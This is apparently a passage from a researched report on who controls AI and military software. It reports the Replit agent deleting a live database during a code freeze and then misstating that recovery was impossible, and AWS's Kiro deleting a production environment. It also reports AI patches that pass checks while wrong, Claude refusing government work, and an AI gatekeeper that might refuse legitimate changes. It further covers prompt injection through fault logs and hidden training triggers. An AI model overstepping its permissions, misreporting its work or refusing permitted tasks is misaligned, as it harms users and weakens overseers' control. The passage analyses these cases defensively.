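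Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical AI reserves control over its lawful military uses. Thayer had filed a brief supporting the government in the Washington case.

On 25 September the Washington judges upheld the other designation by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the difference lay mainly in the wording of the two laws:

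| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage the system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage the product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate it |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Exclusion upheld |

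The law firm Jones Walker had predicted that the department's technical case would fail if the Washington judges accepted that Anthropic could not alter a deployed model. The majority relied on training instead. They held that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, whatever the company's motive, though they had "no reason to doubt" its good intentions. In a passage quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude not to do work that the department considered authorised and necessary.

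Henderson dissented. According to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), she thought the majority had stretched the word "manipulate" too far. Her objection has some force, because every supplier of a language model trains it to refuse some requests. On the majority's reading, the department could exclude almost any supplier if it reasonably judged the refusals a danger to national security.

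On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, which still listed the case as open in November.

### Altering a model, changing the next one, or withholding it

The evidence is strongest on whether Anthropic could interfere with a running model. Nobody showed that it could, and the government stopped relying on the claim. Michael had also written that Anthropic wanted an approval role in operations. He later explained that its leaders had said at a meeting in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company for permission to make an exception to either restriction. That would be a serious constraint in a battle, but it would be contractual, since the company had no technical means of enforcing its terms of use.

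Anthropic, like any other maker, could supply a changed next version. The department can show that Claude has sometimes refused government work. PJ Media reports that the court record describes refusals involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages about violence. In 2025 Claude also refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the government to correct that. These refusals do not show that the company secretly altered a model to obstruct a customer.

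Anthropic's answer that the government can test each model first is weaker than its evidence about access. Testers can find refusals by trying a wide range of military tasks, but they could easily miss a secret trigger planted during training. That danger applies to every supplier's models, so it is a good reason to examine all of them carefully, not just Anthropic's.

The government's position was also inconsistent with a fear of sabotage. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the Justice Department said the designation in the California case would not stop a contractor from using Claude to write software for a national security system, even though a sabotaged model could put a back door in that software.

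A supplier can also withhold the next version. The old model keeps running, but its faults remain while competitors' models improve. Anthropic had offered to help the department move to another supplier, and the department eventually chose to leave.

The move was slow. On 5 March, the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by 1 September. On 10 September, Michael told reporters about 90% of the classified work had moved and the rest would follow by the end of the month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Maven, a Palantir system for analysing intelligence and finding targets, had switched months earlier and that its users now had versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. Michael said relying on one model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute.

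### OpenAI's terms for classified work

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work within hours of the break with Anthropic. OpenAI says the department may use the company's models for all lawful purposes, with limits on domestic surveillance and on directing autonomous weapons. The models run only in the cloud, not on equipment such as drones. OpenAI keeps full discretion over its safety filters and can run and update them itself. Its staff with security clearances stay involved. The company published only extracts from the contract, and the terms may have changed since February.

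Under these terms, OpenAI has more technical power over a deployed model than Anthropic had, according to the California evidence. A filter can block a request or an answer without changing the weights. If OpenAI tightened a filter during an operation, analysts could be refused an answer in the afternoon that they had received in the morning. Claude Gov's monitor could not block requests or answers.

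| | Claude Gov, on the court record | OpenAI's models, as announced |
|---|---|---|
| Who provides the model to users | Contractors' platforms | OpenAI, through the cloud |
| What the safety monitor or filter can do | Record risk scores | Block requests or answers |
| Who can change it during use | Not Anthropic | OpenAI |
| How the supplier enforces its limits | By contract, and by training before delivery | By contract, training and filters |

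Amodei called OpenAI's arrangement "safety theater" in an internal memo that the press obtained. He was not neutral, since he was a competitor who had just lost the work. If the filters are as weak as he implied, they do little to enforce OpenAI's limits. Effective filters could also let OpenAI block a lawful request by mistake, so the department needs advance notice of changes to the filters and a quick way to reverse them. The department apparently accepted this risk from a supplier that had agreed to its wording on lawful use.

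### What F-35 buyers may change

Allied air forces that fly the F-35, a fighter built by Lockheed Martin, similarly depend on the United States, which keeps the source code. In 2009 a programme official told Reuters that no partner country would receive the code, although Britain had pressed for access. Most buyers therefore can't correct the flight software or add a weapon to the jet without American help. Israel negotiated an exception that lets it install some of its own electronic warfare and communications systems.

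F-35 buyers have more control over mission data, the files that help the aircraft recognise radars and other threats. Britain and Australia share a laboratory that prepares these files, and Norway and Italy share another. Both laboratories are at an American air base in Florida and depend on American tools. An F-35 can still fly without new mission data, but it becomes less able to identify an enemy's latest equipment.

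In March 2025, after the Trump administration suspended military aid and intelligence for Ukraine, some Europeans claimed that the United States could disable their F-35s remotely. A spokesman for Hensoldt, a German defence electronics company, told the newspaper *Bild* that such a kill switch was more than a rumour. He offered no technical evidence, and added that it would be easier to ground the aircraft by blocking the system that plans their missions.

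The Pentagon's F-35 office denied that the aircraft had a kill switch, as did the Swiss defence ministry. Belgium's chief of defence, General Frederik Vansina, said that the F-35 was not a remote-controlled aircraft. Outsiders can't inspect the source code to confirm these denials. Even without a kill switch, the United States could put pressure on an ally by withholding software, mission data or spare parts. The ally's fleet would then become less effective over weeks or months.

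In February 2026 the Dutch state secretary for defence, Gijs Tuinman, suggested that a buyer could "jailbreak" an F-35 like an iPhone, that is, break the manufacturer's software locks. He did not explain how. Even if Dutch engineers got past the signature checks, they would still have to write and test flight software without the original source code, and the United States might end its support.

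### Contract terms that settle who may change the model

A force can reduce these risks before it signs a contract. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* notes that in August 2025 the US defence department published a guide to acquiring intellectual property rights in AI systems, less than six months before its disagreement with Anthropic became public. Under US defence purchasing rules, the government normally gets commercial software under the same licence the supplier offers the public, unless the two sides negotiate different terms. That licence is unlikely to cover access to source code or weights.

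The force can negotiate an escrow agreement, under which an independent company holds a copy of the product and releases it to the customer under agreed conditions. For the maintenance agent, these conditions might be the supplier's bankruptcy, the end of support, or a refusal to supply a model the force has already paid for. To run the agent, the force would need the serving software, standing instructions, filters and settings as well as the weights, along with suitable computers. To retrain it, the force would also need the training software and probably much of the data.

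Suppliers have good reason to resist putting a large model's weights in escrow, because the weights are among a company's most valuable assets and a stolen copy can't be recalled. The escrow company could hold the weights encrypted, with the key split between the supplier, the force and a third party so that any two could open them. The supplier could then not block a release that the other two thought justified. The force should rehearse a release every year on a clean computer, because a missing file is much easier to replace while the supplier still exists.

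The contract should also let the force refuse an update. The White House's June memorandum already requires government approval for material changes, and a contract could define these as any change to the weights, standing instructions, filters, numerical settings or serving software. The supplier would have to announce each change, and the force would sign the new files before any computer accepted them. The supplier would also have to support the previous version for a fixed time, so that the force could refuse an update and still have a working model.

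Filters that the supplier runs need a separate rule. If the supplier finds a way to make the agent reveal secrets, waiting a month for approval would be dangerous. The contract could let the supplier tighten a filter immediately, provided it told the force at once and a named officer could restore the old filter. The supplier might reserve the right to end the service if that officer reversed a change it considered essential, but only after the agreed notice.

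The Washington ruling suggests another contract term. The supplier could list the kinds of task the model has been trained to refuse, and agree not to add to the list without approval. Testers would check each new version against the list. Neither side can predict everything a language model will refuse, so the contract should treat an unexpected refusal as a fault to correct. It should treat a refusal as a breach only if the supplier deliberately added it without approval.

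The notice a supplier must give before leaving should be based on how long it takes to replace its model. Even with the president's backing and other suppliers ready to take over, the Pentagon had moved only about 90% of its classified work after six months. A contract that let the supplier leave after 30 days would have left much of that work without support. The armed forces can measure the time they need by moving one real task to another model and counting the days until that model passes the same tests.

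That exercise also gives the force a tested replacement for that task. On the aircraft, the force could keep a second model ready by running it alongside the main agent, as it would when trying out a new version. This takes money and computing time, and the force would have to repeat the tests whenever either model changed. The second model should come from a different supplier and run on a different company's computers, so that a single dispute or failure can't remove both.

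## AI agents that write and approve changes

Whichever supplier's model the patrol aircraft's maintenance agent uses, the agent can change software only if the force gives it the means. A language model produces text. Ordinary software around the model turns some of that text into actions, such as opening a file or running a test, and the computers involved can allow or refuse each action. Before the agent can put a correction into the flight software, it needs:

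- an identity, meaning an account that other computers recognise;
- a credential, such as a key or a digital pass, which proves that a request comes from that account;
- write access to the source code or the installed program;
- a way to start a build.

The quickest way to supply all four is to run the agent under the technician's account. The agent then has all the technician's rights, including ones its task does not need, and the log records changes by either of them under the technician's name. With a separate account, the force can limit the agent's rights and trace its actions.

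An agent can leak its credentials if its key is in the text the model reads, because the model may copy the key into a message or a program. The surrounding software can instead hold the key and attach it to permitted requests, so the model never receives it.

Permission to edit source code can give an agent more power than the access list shows. Build instructions are often stored in the same folder as the source code. An agent that can edit those instructions can change what the build server does, and the server may have permissions the agent lacks, such as permission to use a signing key.

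### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 article by Hardy, describes a program that used its own authority on behalf of someone who lacked it. The program was a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler kept statistics in a file in its own folder, so the operating system let it write to any file there, including Tymshare's billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging information. When one user named the billing file, the operating system let the compiler overwrite the records.

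Hardy argues that the code for writing debugging information was correct until Tymshare gave the compiler a licence to write in its own folder. The compiler then had authority from two sources, the licence and the user, and could not separate them. Checking for the billing file's name would have left other sensitive files exposed, and banning access to the whole folder would have blocked people entitled to use it. Tymshare added a command that let the compiler choose which authority to use, but some programs soon needed more than two authorities.

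Hardy's remedy was the capability, which both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. CHERI later applied capabilities to memory. Under Hardy's remedy, the user would have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user without access to the billing records would not have had one for them. Hardy had a stake in the idea, since he was the senior architect at Key Logic, whose operating system KeyKOS uses capabilities. He warned that systems that only added capabilities to older access rules sometimes lost more than they gained.

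An AI agent is easier to confuse than a compiler. A language model receives its orders and the material it works on as one stream of tokens, and it may treat a sentence in the material as an order. Exploiting this is called prompt injection. The maintenance agent reads fault logs that any technician can write. If a log entry contains an instruction to change a file and the agent follows it, the agent makes the change with its own rights, even if the person who wrote the entry has no access to that file. *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), an article from the security company Semgrep, also compares AI agents to compilers and recommends capabilities for the agents.

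Suppliers can train models to ignore such sentences, and filters can catch some of them, but either method may fail on untested wording. Capabilities limit the damage more reliably. An agent that holds only the right to read one log and propose a correction cannot be tricked into deleting the target file. It could still propose a harmful correction, so somebody has to examine its proposals. The force could also borrow from Biba's low-water mark policy and withdraw the agent's more dangerous rights once it has read an unverified log.

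### Finding and fixing flaws in the AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, tested whether AI systems could correct software without human help. In the final, seven teams' systems ran on their own for about 143 hours, searching widely used open-source programs for security flaws and writing patches to correct them. Of the 63 flaws the organisers had planted, the systems together found 54 and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch.

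The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18, while *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) counted 25 from the competition's records. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the teams found 83 flaws in a follow-up round that closed in March 2026.

DARPA gives an average cost of about $152 per task. Its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts four kinds of success as tasks: proving a flaw, patching it, assessing a report of a flaw, and correctly linking these results. The teams spent a total of $359,000 on computing and AI models, or about $8,300 for each of the 43 patched flaws, though that money also paid for the other work and for several teams to fix the same flaw. Neither figure includes the cost of having people check the patches.

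Careful review of AI-written patches matters because automatic checks can miss errors. Zhang and colleagues gave two AI agents programs with planted flaws, along with inputs that triggered them. The agents were Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, and a simple agent built for security patches. Automatic checks confirmed that each patched program still built, no longer failed on the triggering input, and passed its functional tests. Two reviewers then examined the patches by hand. They judged that 20 of Claude Code's 53 patches and 26 of the other agent's 57 were wrong despite passing every automatic check.

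Some of those patches stopped a crash without correcting its cause. Several stopped an infinite loop by setting an arbitrary limit on repetitions. One stopped a crash in image software but gave pixels at the edges the wrong colours. A similar patch to navigation software could stop a crash but leave the aircraft's calculated position slightly wrong.

The seven competing systems' patches were also sometimes wrong, with accuracy ranging from 23% to 100%. The more accurate systems tended to test each patch against several triggering inputs, run the patched program on many random inputs, or have a model criticise the patch. Zhang and colleagues include researchers from Georgia Tech, which was part of the winning team, but they put that team's accuracy at about 84%, below the highest score. Both coding agents in the separate test used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, and newer models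 may make fewer of these mistakes.

Deliberate sabotage was a small part of the contest. Some planted back doors had labels that revealed them, so an agent could fix them by deleting the labelled code. One back door in a Java library was disguised, and neither the competitors nor the two coding agents produced a valid patch for it. The contest is good evidence that AI can find and repair accidental flaws quickly, but much weaker evidence on whether AI could replace the people who look for sabotage in nuclear software.

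### Twice the output, with less human review

When agents write more code, someone has to review it. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a target of doubling output with AI within a year. Output was measured in pull requests, which are proposed changes that other developers can review before someone merges them into the main code.

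The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. By then AI was writing about 90% of them. Some of the increase would probably have happened without AI. He et al. compared each developer before and after adopting the tools, allowed for trends that affected everyone, and more cautiously estimated that the tools multiplied pull requests by 1.46.

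The total number of pull requests grew even faster, to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew by half. Each reviewer's load therefore doubled. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Applying these percentages to every 100 earlier pull requests gives a rough picture of the change:

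| Human review | Earlier | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approval without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People wrote comments on more changes than before, but the number that no human reviewed rose about ninefold.

This did not cause an obvious collapse in quality. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that reverted, or undid, an earlier change also fell slightly. But developers revert a change only after someone notices a problem, so a hidden back door would not have affected that figure. He and colleagues also warn that their measures miss defects, service failures and code that later proves hard to maintain.

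The company makes customer-support products for businesses, so it could accept more risk than an air force can with flight software. Its experience might also overstate how much more work military reviewers would face. AI adoption raised output by 44% in code repositories started since 2022. In older repositories, the increase was only 12% and not statistically significant, and much military software is older still.

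AI-written work also gets less review outside this company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations working on AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The typical rate for those with signs of AI use was about eight percentage points lower, but the gap vanished when the analysis gave each contributor equal weight, so a few prolific people may explain it. The rate fell below 30% among "fleet operators", the contributors whose work showed the most automation, though it had been only about 50% for that group even before agents came into use.

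*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that, in its sample of open-source projects, 67.5% of pull requests written by people with AI came from contributors who did not own the code they were changing. Projects approved these requests faster and with less scrutiny than similar work from core members. A force should review such requests more slowly and closely than core members' work, because a newcomer who relies on an agent is less likely to notice the agent's mistakes.

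### Two failures in production

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building a program with an agent from the American company Replit. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nothing should change, and had told the agent to show him every proposed change first. The agent deleted the live database anyway. It could do this because Replit gave agents working on a program in development access to the data that the finished program used.

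The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but according to Fortune (2025), he recovered it himself. SFist (2025) reports that the agent also wrote that it had "panicked". A language model generates such explanations in the same way as its other text, so investigators need a separate record of what the agent did.

Replit did not dispute the agent's role. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. The company began automatically separating development databases from live ones, improved its tools for restoring data, and added a mode in which the agent can plan but not make changes. These safeguards are better than Lemkin's freeze, which was only an instruction the model could fail to follow.

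The second failure happened at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. In February 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that AWS engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, change a system in December 2025. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and customers lost a service for 13 hours. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the newspaper found that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers who used them, and that no second person had to approve the change.

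Amazon rejects the newspaper's explanation. It says the failure was a user error, because someone had configured a role with the wrong access rights, and that any tool or manual action could have had the same result. It adds that the failure affected only AWS Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking spending, in one region. The company told the *Financial Times* that the engineer had broader permissions than expected, and that Kiro requests authorisation by default. The newspaper also reported a second failure involving another AI tool. Amazon says the claim that this second failure affected AWS is entirely false.

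The two accounts can be reconciled. Amazon is right that a person with the same access role could have deleted the same system, but the engineers had let an agent choose the action, and the access controls did not stop it. Amazon later required a second person to review access to live systems, which would help against careless engineers as well as faulty agents.

A similar dispute followed in March over failures at Amazon's online shop. Fortune (2026) reports that an internal document had listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that someone deleted the reference before a meeting. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and that AI did not cause it. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without the records, which is a good reason for a force to log an agent's actions separately from its user's.

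### Agents in the Pentagon

GenAI.mil, the US Defense Department's platform for commercial AI models, opened in December 2025. By the following summer it had 1.7 million users and more than 100,000 custom agents, according to Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, an article about the department's chief AI officer. The total does not show how many agents can change software or records, and many probably only search documents or draft text. But if one in a hundred can make changes, the department has at least 1,000 such accounts to track, and each needs a named owner who will close it when it is no longer useful.

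Edwards reports that the department is also piloting agents to automate parts of the process that leads to an authorization to operate. Stanley said that generative AI could do many of the compliance tasks for which people now type out "massive pages of documents". He added that authorization can take up to two years, by which time the software or AI model may be out of date. An agent that gathers test results and fills in forms could save much of that time. The pilot becomes riskier if officials start to rely on the agent to judge whether the evidence is good enough.

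Another pilot concerns the secrecy labels that control who may read a file. In a 5 October 2026 memorandum, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a small trial of automated classification within six months. It will use the Air Force's Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of AI-aided tools. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026) reports that, if the trial succeeds, ACME will become the "single, digital authoritative reference" for the department's original classification decisions. Specially designated officials have historically made those decisions, which determine what information needs protection and at what level.

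The Air Force described three problems that automation might ease: high error rates, frequent over-classification and a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. At one page a minute, reading that backlog would occupy roughly 1,300 people for a year. Josh Wallin, who studies AI at the Center for a New American Security, told DefenseScoop that automation could reduce mislabelling and help allies share information. He also worried that the system might mislabel something sensitive without anyone noticing. An adversary could also combine several harmless releases to work out a secret.

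No other control would catch a labeling mistake. The "no read up" rule depends on the file's label, and the computer cannot detect a wrong one. If ACME marked a Secret target file as Unclassified, the reference monitor would correctly apply the rule and let uncleared users read the file. Anyone able to alter ACME's reference records could therefore open files without changing their access lists. Even an error rate of one in a thousand would mislabel 140,000 pages of the backlog. It is not yet clear whether a person will have to confirm each label.

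### When AI writes the change, the evidence and the approval

AI can now do much of the work of the author, reviewer and approver in the four-person arrangement described earlier. Suppose the maintenance agent wrongly concludes that the geofence does not use the navigation software's position. Based on that conclusion, it writes a correction, an impact analysis that leaves out the geofence, and a set of tests that never run it. An AI reviewer reads the analysis, sees that every test has passed and recommends approval. The engineering officer, who has 40 other changes waiting, approves the correction.

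The log lists separate steps, but they all depend on the same mistake. Dual authorization would not help much if the second officer read the same analysis. Giving the AI author and reviewer separate accounts would not help much either, especially if both are copies of one model.

The force can restore some independence by getting evidence from sources other than the agent. An ordinary program can search the source code and list everything that uses the aircraft's position, without relying on the agent's account. A person can write the main tests before the agent starts work, and the agent should not be allowed to change them. Clark and Wilson's ban on certifiers running the procedures they certify applies here too, so the agent should not be able to edit the program that decides whether its work has passed.

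AI reviewers are still useful because they can read every change at any hour and may find flaws that a tired officer would miss. The safest arrangement is to let an AI reviewer hold up a change but not approve one. A mistaken objection then delays the change, but a person can overrule it. If the AI misses a flaw, the change goes through only if people miss it too. Because the AI reads text written by the change's author, it is also open to prompt injection and should have no rights beyond recording its findings.

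### Permissions for the maintenance agent

When the technician asks the agent to investigate a navigation fault, a separate server first issues a credential for that task alone. The credential might carry these limits:

```
agent         maintenance-07, working for technician 12
task          navigation fault 318
may read      navigation source code, fault log 318
may write     proposal 318
may start     test build of proposal 318
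expires       2 hours after issue
```

The agent works on a copy of the source code and cannot reach the aircraft. If the agent makes a mistake, it can ruin proposal 318, but the technician can delete that proposal. A direct connection to the flight software would have allowed a failure like the one at Replit.

The credential names the technician but gives the agent only part of the technician's access. To let the agent use another file, the technician has to grant access to it. This follows Hardy's approach, in which the right to use a file comes with the request.

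The agent cannot renew the credential itself. A thief who copied it at a random moment would have an hour to use it on average, compared with 45 days for a key that lasted 90 days. Short lifetimes are a nuisance when a task takes longer than expected, but the technician can check what the agent has done so far and then ask the server for another credential.

Once the agent has written a correction, the build server compiles it and runs the tests. The agent may start this process but cannot edit the build instructions, and the test build runs on a machine that holds no signing key. The reviewer then sees every added and deleted line before reading the agent's summary. For changes to settings or data, the reviewer should also see the practical effect, such as "delete the live database and create an empty one" rather than "update environment".

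As in the four-person arrangement, approval covers only the hash of the file that people reviewed, so the agent needs a new approval even if it only corrects a comment afterwards. The agent cannot sign updates. The signing key stays with the people who approve them, or is split among several holders. A deceived agent can then submit a harmful change but cannot make the aircraft accept it. The technician installs the signed version using the usual procedure.

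All the agent's requests pass through a gateway that records them on another machine. The agent has no account on that machine and cannot alter or erase the records. The gateway should record which files the agent read as well as what it changed. If a log entry misled the agent, investigators can then find that entry and check whether other agents read it. Under NIST's rule on audit records, the person who manages the agent's permissions should not control the machine that stores the records.

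These steps are of little use if the reviewers are overwhelmed. He and colleagues advise organisations to plan review capacity, set targets for how thoroughly people review changes, and decide in advance which changes may go ahead without human review. For example, a reviewer who has three hours a day for reviews and needs 45 minutes to read a change properly can handle four changes a day. If the agents produce ten, the force can train more reviewers or make the agents wait, but it should not let the other six through just because the tests passed.

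Some actions are safe enough for the agent to take alone. It might restart a test machine or restore a development database from a backup. In flight, when nobody can review new code, the agent could choose from a short list of responses that engineers had already tested and signed, such as switching to a backup navigation program. The force would have to test how the agent chooses as well as each response, because switching at the wrong moment could endanger the aircraft.

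## When one AI system is the only route for changes

The patrol aircraft's maintenance agent can propose a change, but people approve and sign it. Suppose the force instead puts one AI system in charge of approving changes for its whole fleet. Technicians, suppliers and commanders all send their requests to it, and no aircraft installs anything without its approval.

There is a strong argument for making one AI system the only route for changes. A reference monitor has to check every access, so any route that avoids the check defeats its purpose. If a technician's service laptop, a supplier's update link and a commander's override can each change an aircraft's code, the force has to guard all three, because an enemy needs to defeat only one. With a single route, the force can concentrate its protection on it and find every change in one log. An AI gatekeeper could also handle requests at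 any hour.

### Enforcing a decision and making it

This argument supports having one place where the aircraft accepts or rejects software. It doesn't follow that a single judge should decide which software is good. Network engineers separate the two jobs. A policy decision point judges each request, and a policy enforcement point carries out the decision. NSA's *Automation and Orchestration Pillar* lists them as separate technologies. On the aircraft, they might work like this:

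```
decision-maker       reads the request, code and test results,
                     then signs the file's hash or refuses

enforcement point    hashes the file and checks the signature,
                     then installs the file or stops
```

The enforcement point can be a short program that analysts examine completely, as Anderson required, but nobody can examine the decision-maker that way, because it is a model with billions of weights. If the force gave the model direct write access to the flight software and relied on it to refuse bad requests, the whole model would become part of the trusted computing base.

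Separating judgment from enforcement also lets the force replace the gatekeeper. The enforcement point holds a list of keys whose signatures it accepts. The force can suspend the gatekeeper by removing its key from the list and adding the key of another model or a group of officers. Whoever controls the list has more power than the gatekeeper, so the gatekeeper must not control it.

No military system is publicly known to use an AI model as the only route for changes, although armed forces publish little about such controls. The nearest public plans concern zero trust, in which a network checks every request instead of trusting everyone inside it. A US Defense Department roadmap lists policy decision points, artificial intelligence and automated policies among the capabilities the department wants, but that does not mean an AI model alone will decide on requests. A speaker quoted by MeriTalk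 said his side used automation where the risk was low and included people as the risk rose. The AI tool in the U.S. Army's *Army Innovators Automate Path to Zero Trust with Artificial Intelligence* helps system owners assess whether their systems meet zero-trust requirements, which is different from approving changes.

An AI-only route is therefore a design question for now. The best evidence on it comes from ordinary systems in which one person or program had a similar role.

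### When the gatekeeper is unavailable or refuses

An AI gatekeeper can fail in five ways. It can be unavailable, refuse a good change, approve a bad one, fall under an enemy's control, or need a repair that only it can approve.

When one AI system is the only route for changes to an aircraft's software, nobody can change that software if the AI system's computers lose power, its network link breaks or its supplier withdraws it. The aircraft can still fly with its existing software, so the failure may seem minor at first. It becomes serious when the military has to correct a dangerous fault before the next mission. An enemy who has found a flaw in the flight software could attack the AI system's network link to delay the correction.

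A wrong refusal is harder to recognise because the gatekeeper appears to be working. The model might mistake a correction to weapon software for sabotage, or the supplier's training might make it refuse some kinds of military work. Staff then have to decide whether the refusal is a mistake or a warning. If they reword the request until the gatekeeper accepts it, they may get a harmful change through.

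In 2008 San Francisco's city government lost control of its own network because only one engineer could change it. According to the California Court of Appeal's *People v. Childs* (2013), Terry Childs, the city's principal network engineer, built a fibre-optic network called FiberWAN. From spring 2007 he alone had the passwords needed to administer it. His supervisor, Herbert Tong, learned this in May but did not confront Childs for fear that he would work less hard on the unfinished network. Tong also believed that a recovery feature on the devices would let a new administrator set a new password.

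Childs later disabled that feature on the devices in city departments. He could not disable it on the central devices, so he kept their settings only in memory that loses its contents without power. Anyone who restarted one of those devices to recover the password would have erased its settings.

On 9 July 2008 managers told Childs they were reassigning him and asked for the passwords. He gave them false ones. For 12 days the network carried the city's traffic normally, but nobody else could diagnose faults, change settings or connect new departments. The city postponed electrical work at its data centre because a power cut might have erased the settings. On 21 July Childs gave the correct passwords to the mayor through his lawyer. The city spent $646,000 on consultants and another $220,000 in staff time to regain access. A jury convicted Childs of disrupting or denying computer services,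 and he received a four-year prison sentence.

Childs testified that he was protecting the network from managers who were too lax about security. The managers had asked him for the passwords while a speakerphone was connected to another site, which three experts called unwise. An AI gatekeeper might also refuse a legitimate order for reasons that are partly sound.

The city could not overrule the refusal. According to Courthouse News, the appeal court noted that the city could neither appoint a new administrator nor remove Childs's access. On the aircraft, officers who control the list of accepted keys could do both.

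### When the gatekeeper approves a harmful change

On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike released an update that crashed Windows computers around the world. Its protection software, called a sensor, runs partly in the Windows kernel. The company regularly sends the sensor data files describing new attack patterns to look for, and a program called the Content Validator checks each file before release.

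CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a disagreement over a single number. The definition for one kind of file listed 21 inputs, but the sensor's code supplied only 20:

```
validator:   expects 21 inputs     approves the file
sensor:      supplies 20 inputs    tries to read a 21st and crashes
```

Earlier files accepted any value for the 21st input, so the sensor never had to read it, but one of the patterns released on 19 July required a particular value. The validator missed the mismatch because it checked the file against the written definition without running it in the sensor's code.

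In an earlier statement quoted in TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*, the company said it released the file because of its original tests, its trust in the validator's checks and the success of previous files. A force could easily come to trust an AI gatekeeper in the same way after a few hundred good decisions, but that record would provide little evidence of how the gatekeeper would handle a new kind of change.

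Computers that were online during a 78-minute period automatically installed the faulty CrowdStrike file, according to heise online's *CrowdStrike outages*. The article cites Microsoft's initial estimate that at least 8.5 million devices were affected. CrowdStrike has since begun releasing such files in stages, starting with a small group of machines, and lets customers choose when to install them. If the first group had contained 1% of the affected devices and the company had stopped there, about 85,000 would have crashed.

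The force could build the same precaution into its enforcement points. One grounded aircraft would install each change first. The other aircraft would accept it only with a signed report that the first aircraft had started correctly and passed its tests. This would limit the damage from a wrong approval without relying on the gatekeeper to detect its own mistake.

CrowdStrike describes the faulty file as configuration data, not code. Under the US Air Force's nuclear manual, such a file would count as software if it affected what a weapon system did. A force that let data files bypass its gatekeeper could suffer a similar failure.

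### When an enemy controls the gatekeeper

If every change must go through one AI system, an enemy who takes it over can approve harmful changes and reject the corrections that would remove them. The system's record may still look excellent if it handles all other requests normally.

Compilers have a similar weakness. In a 1974 report, Paul Karger and Roger Schell, who evaluated the security of Multics for the US Air Force, pointed out that an attacker could hide a back door in its compiler. Engineers had written the compiler in the language it translated and used each version to build the next, so a corrupted version could insert the back door into its successors. The report covered this idea in only a few lines, according to Multicians, a website about the history of Multics. In *Thirty Years Later* (2002), Karger and Schell rated their demonstration that malicious software could subvert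 the protection mechanism as considerably more important than any individual flaw they found.

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, made the attack famous in a 1984 lecture. His corrupted compiler works roughly like this:

```
when compiling the login program:    add a secret password
when compiling the compiler:         add both of these rules
when compiling anything else:        compile it correctly
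```

Once the corrupted compiler is in use, the attacker deletes the two rules from its source code. A reviewer who reads the source will find nothing wrong. An engineer who compiles that clean source with the corrupted compiler will get another corrupted compiler. Daring Fireball's *Ken Thompson* (2015) quotes Thompson's moral: "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, developed a test that uses a second, independent compiler. Henry Spencer had suggested the idea in a short online post in 1998. Call the suspect compiler A and the second compiler T. In the simplest case, A's makers say they built it by having A compile its own source code. The test then has three steps:

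```
1.  compile A's source code with T          result: B
2.  compile A's source code with B          result: C
3.  compare C with A, bit for bit
```

T is a different compiler, so B will usually contain different machine instructions from A. But B and an untampered A come from the same source code, so they should behave the same way. Given A's source code, both should produce the same file, so C should match A exactly. If A contains Thompson's two rules, C will lack them because T does not contain them, and the comparison will fail.

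The test works only if A's source code describes a compiler that gives the same output every time. T must be able to compile that source code and must contain nothing that would affect the result. T can be slow, and it can even contain malicious code aimed at another program. Wheeler proved that the method works under stated assumptions and demonstrated it on four compilers. One was GCC, which is large and widely used. Another was a small, deliberately corrupted compiler, and the test detected the corruption.

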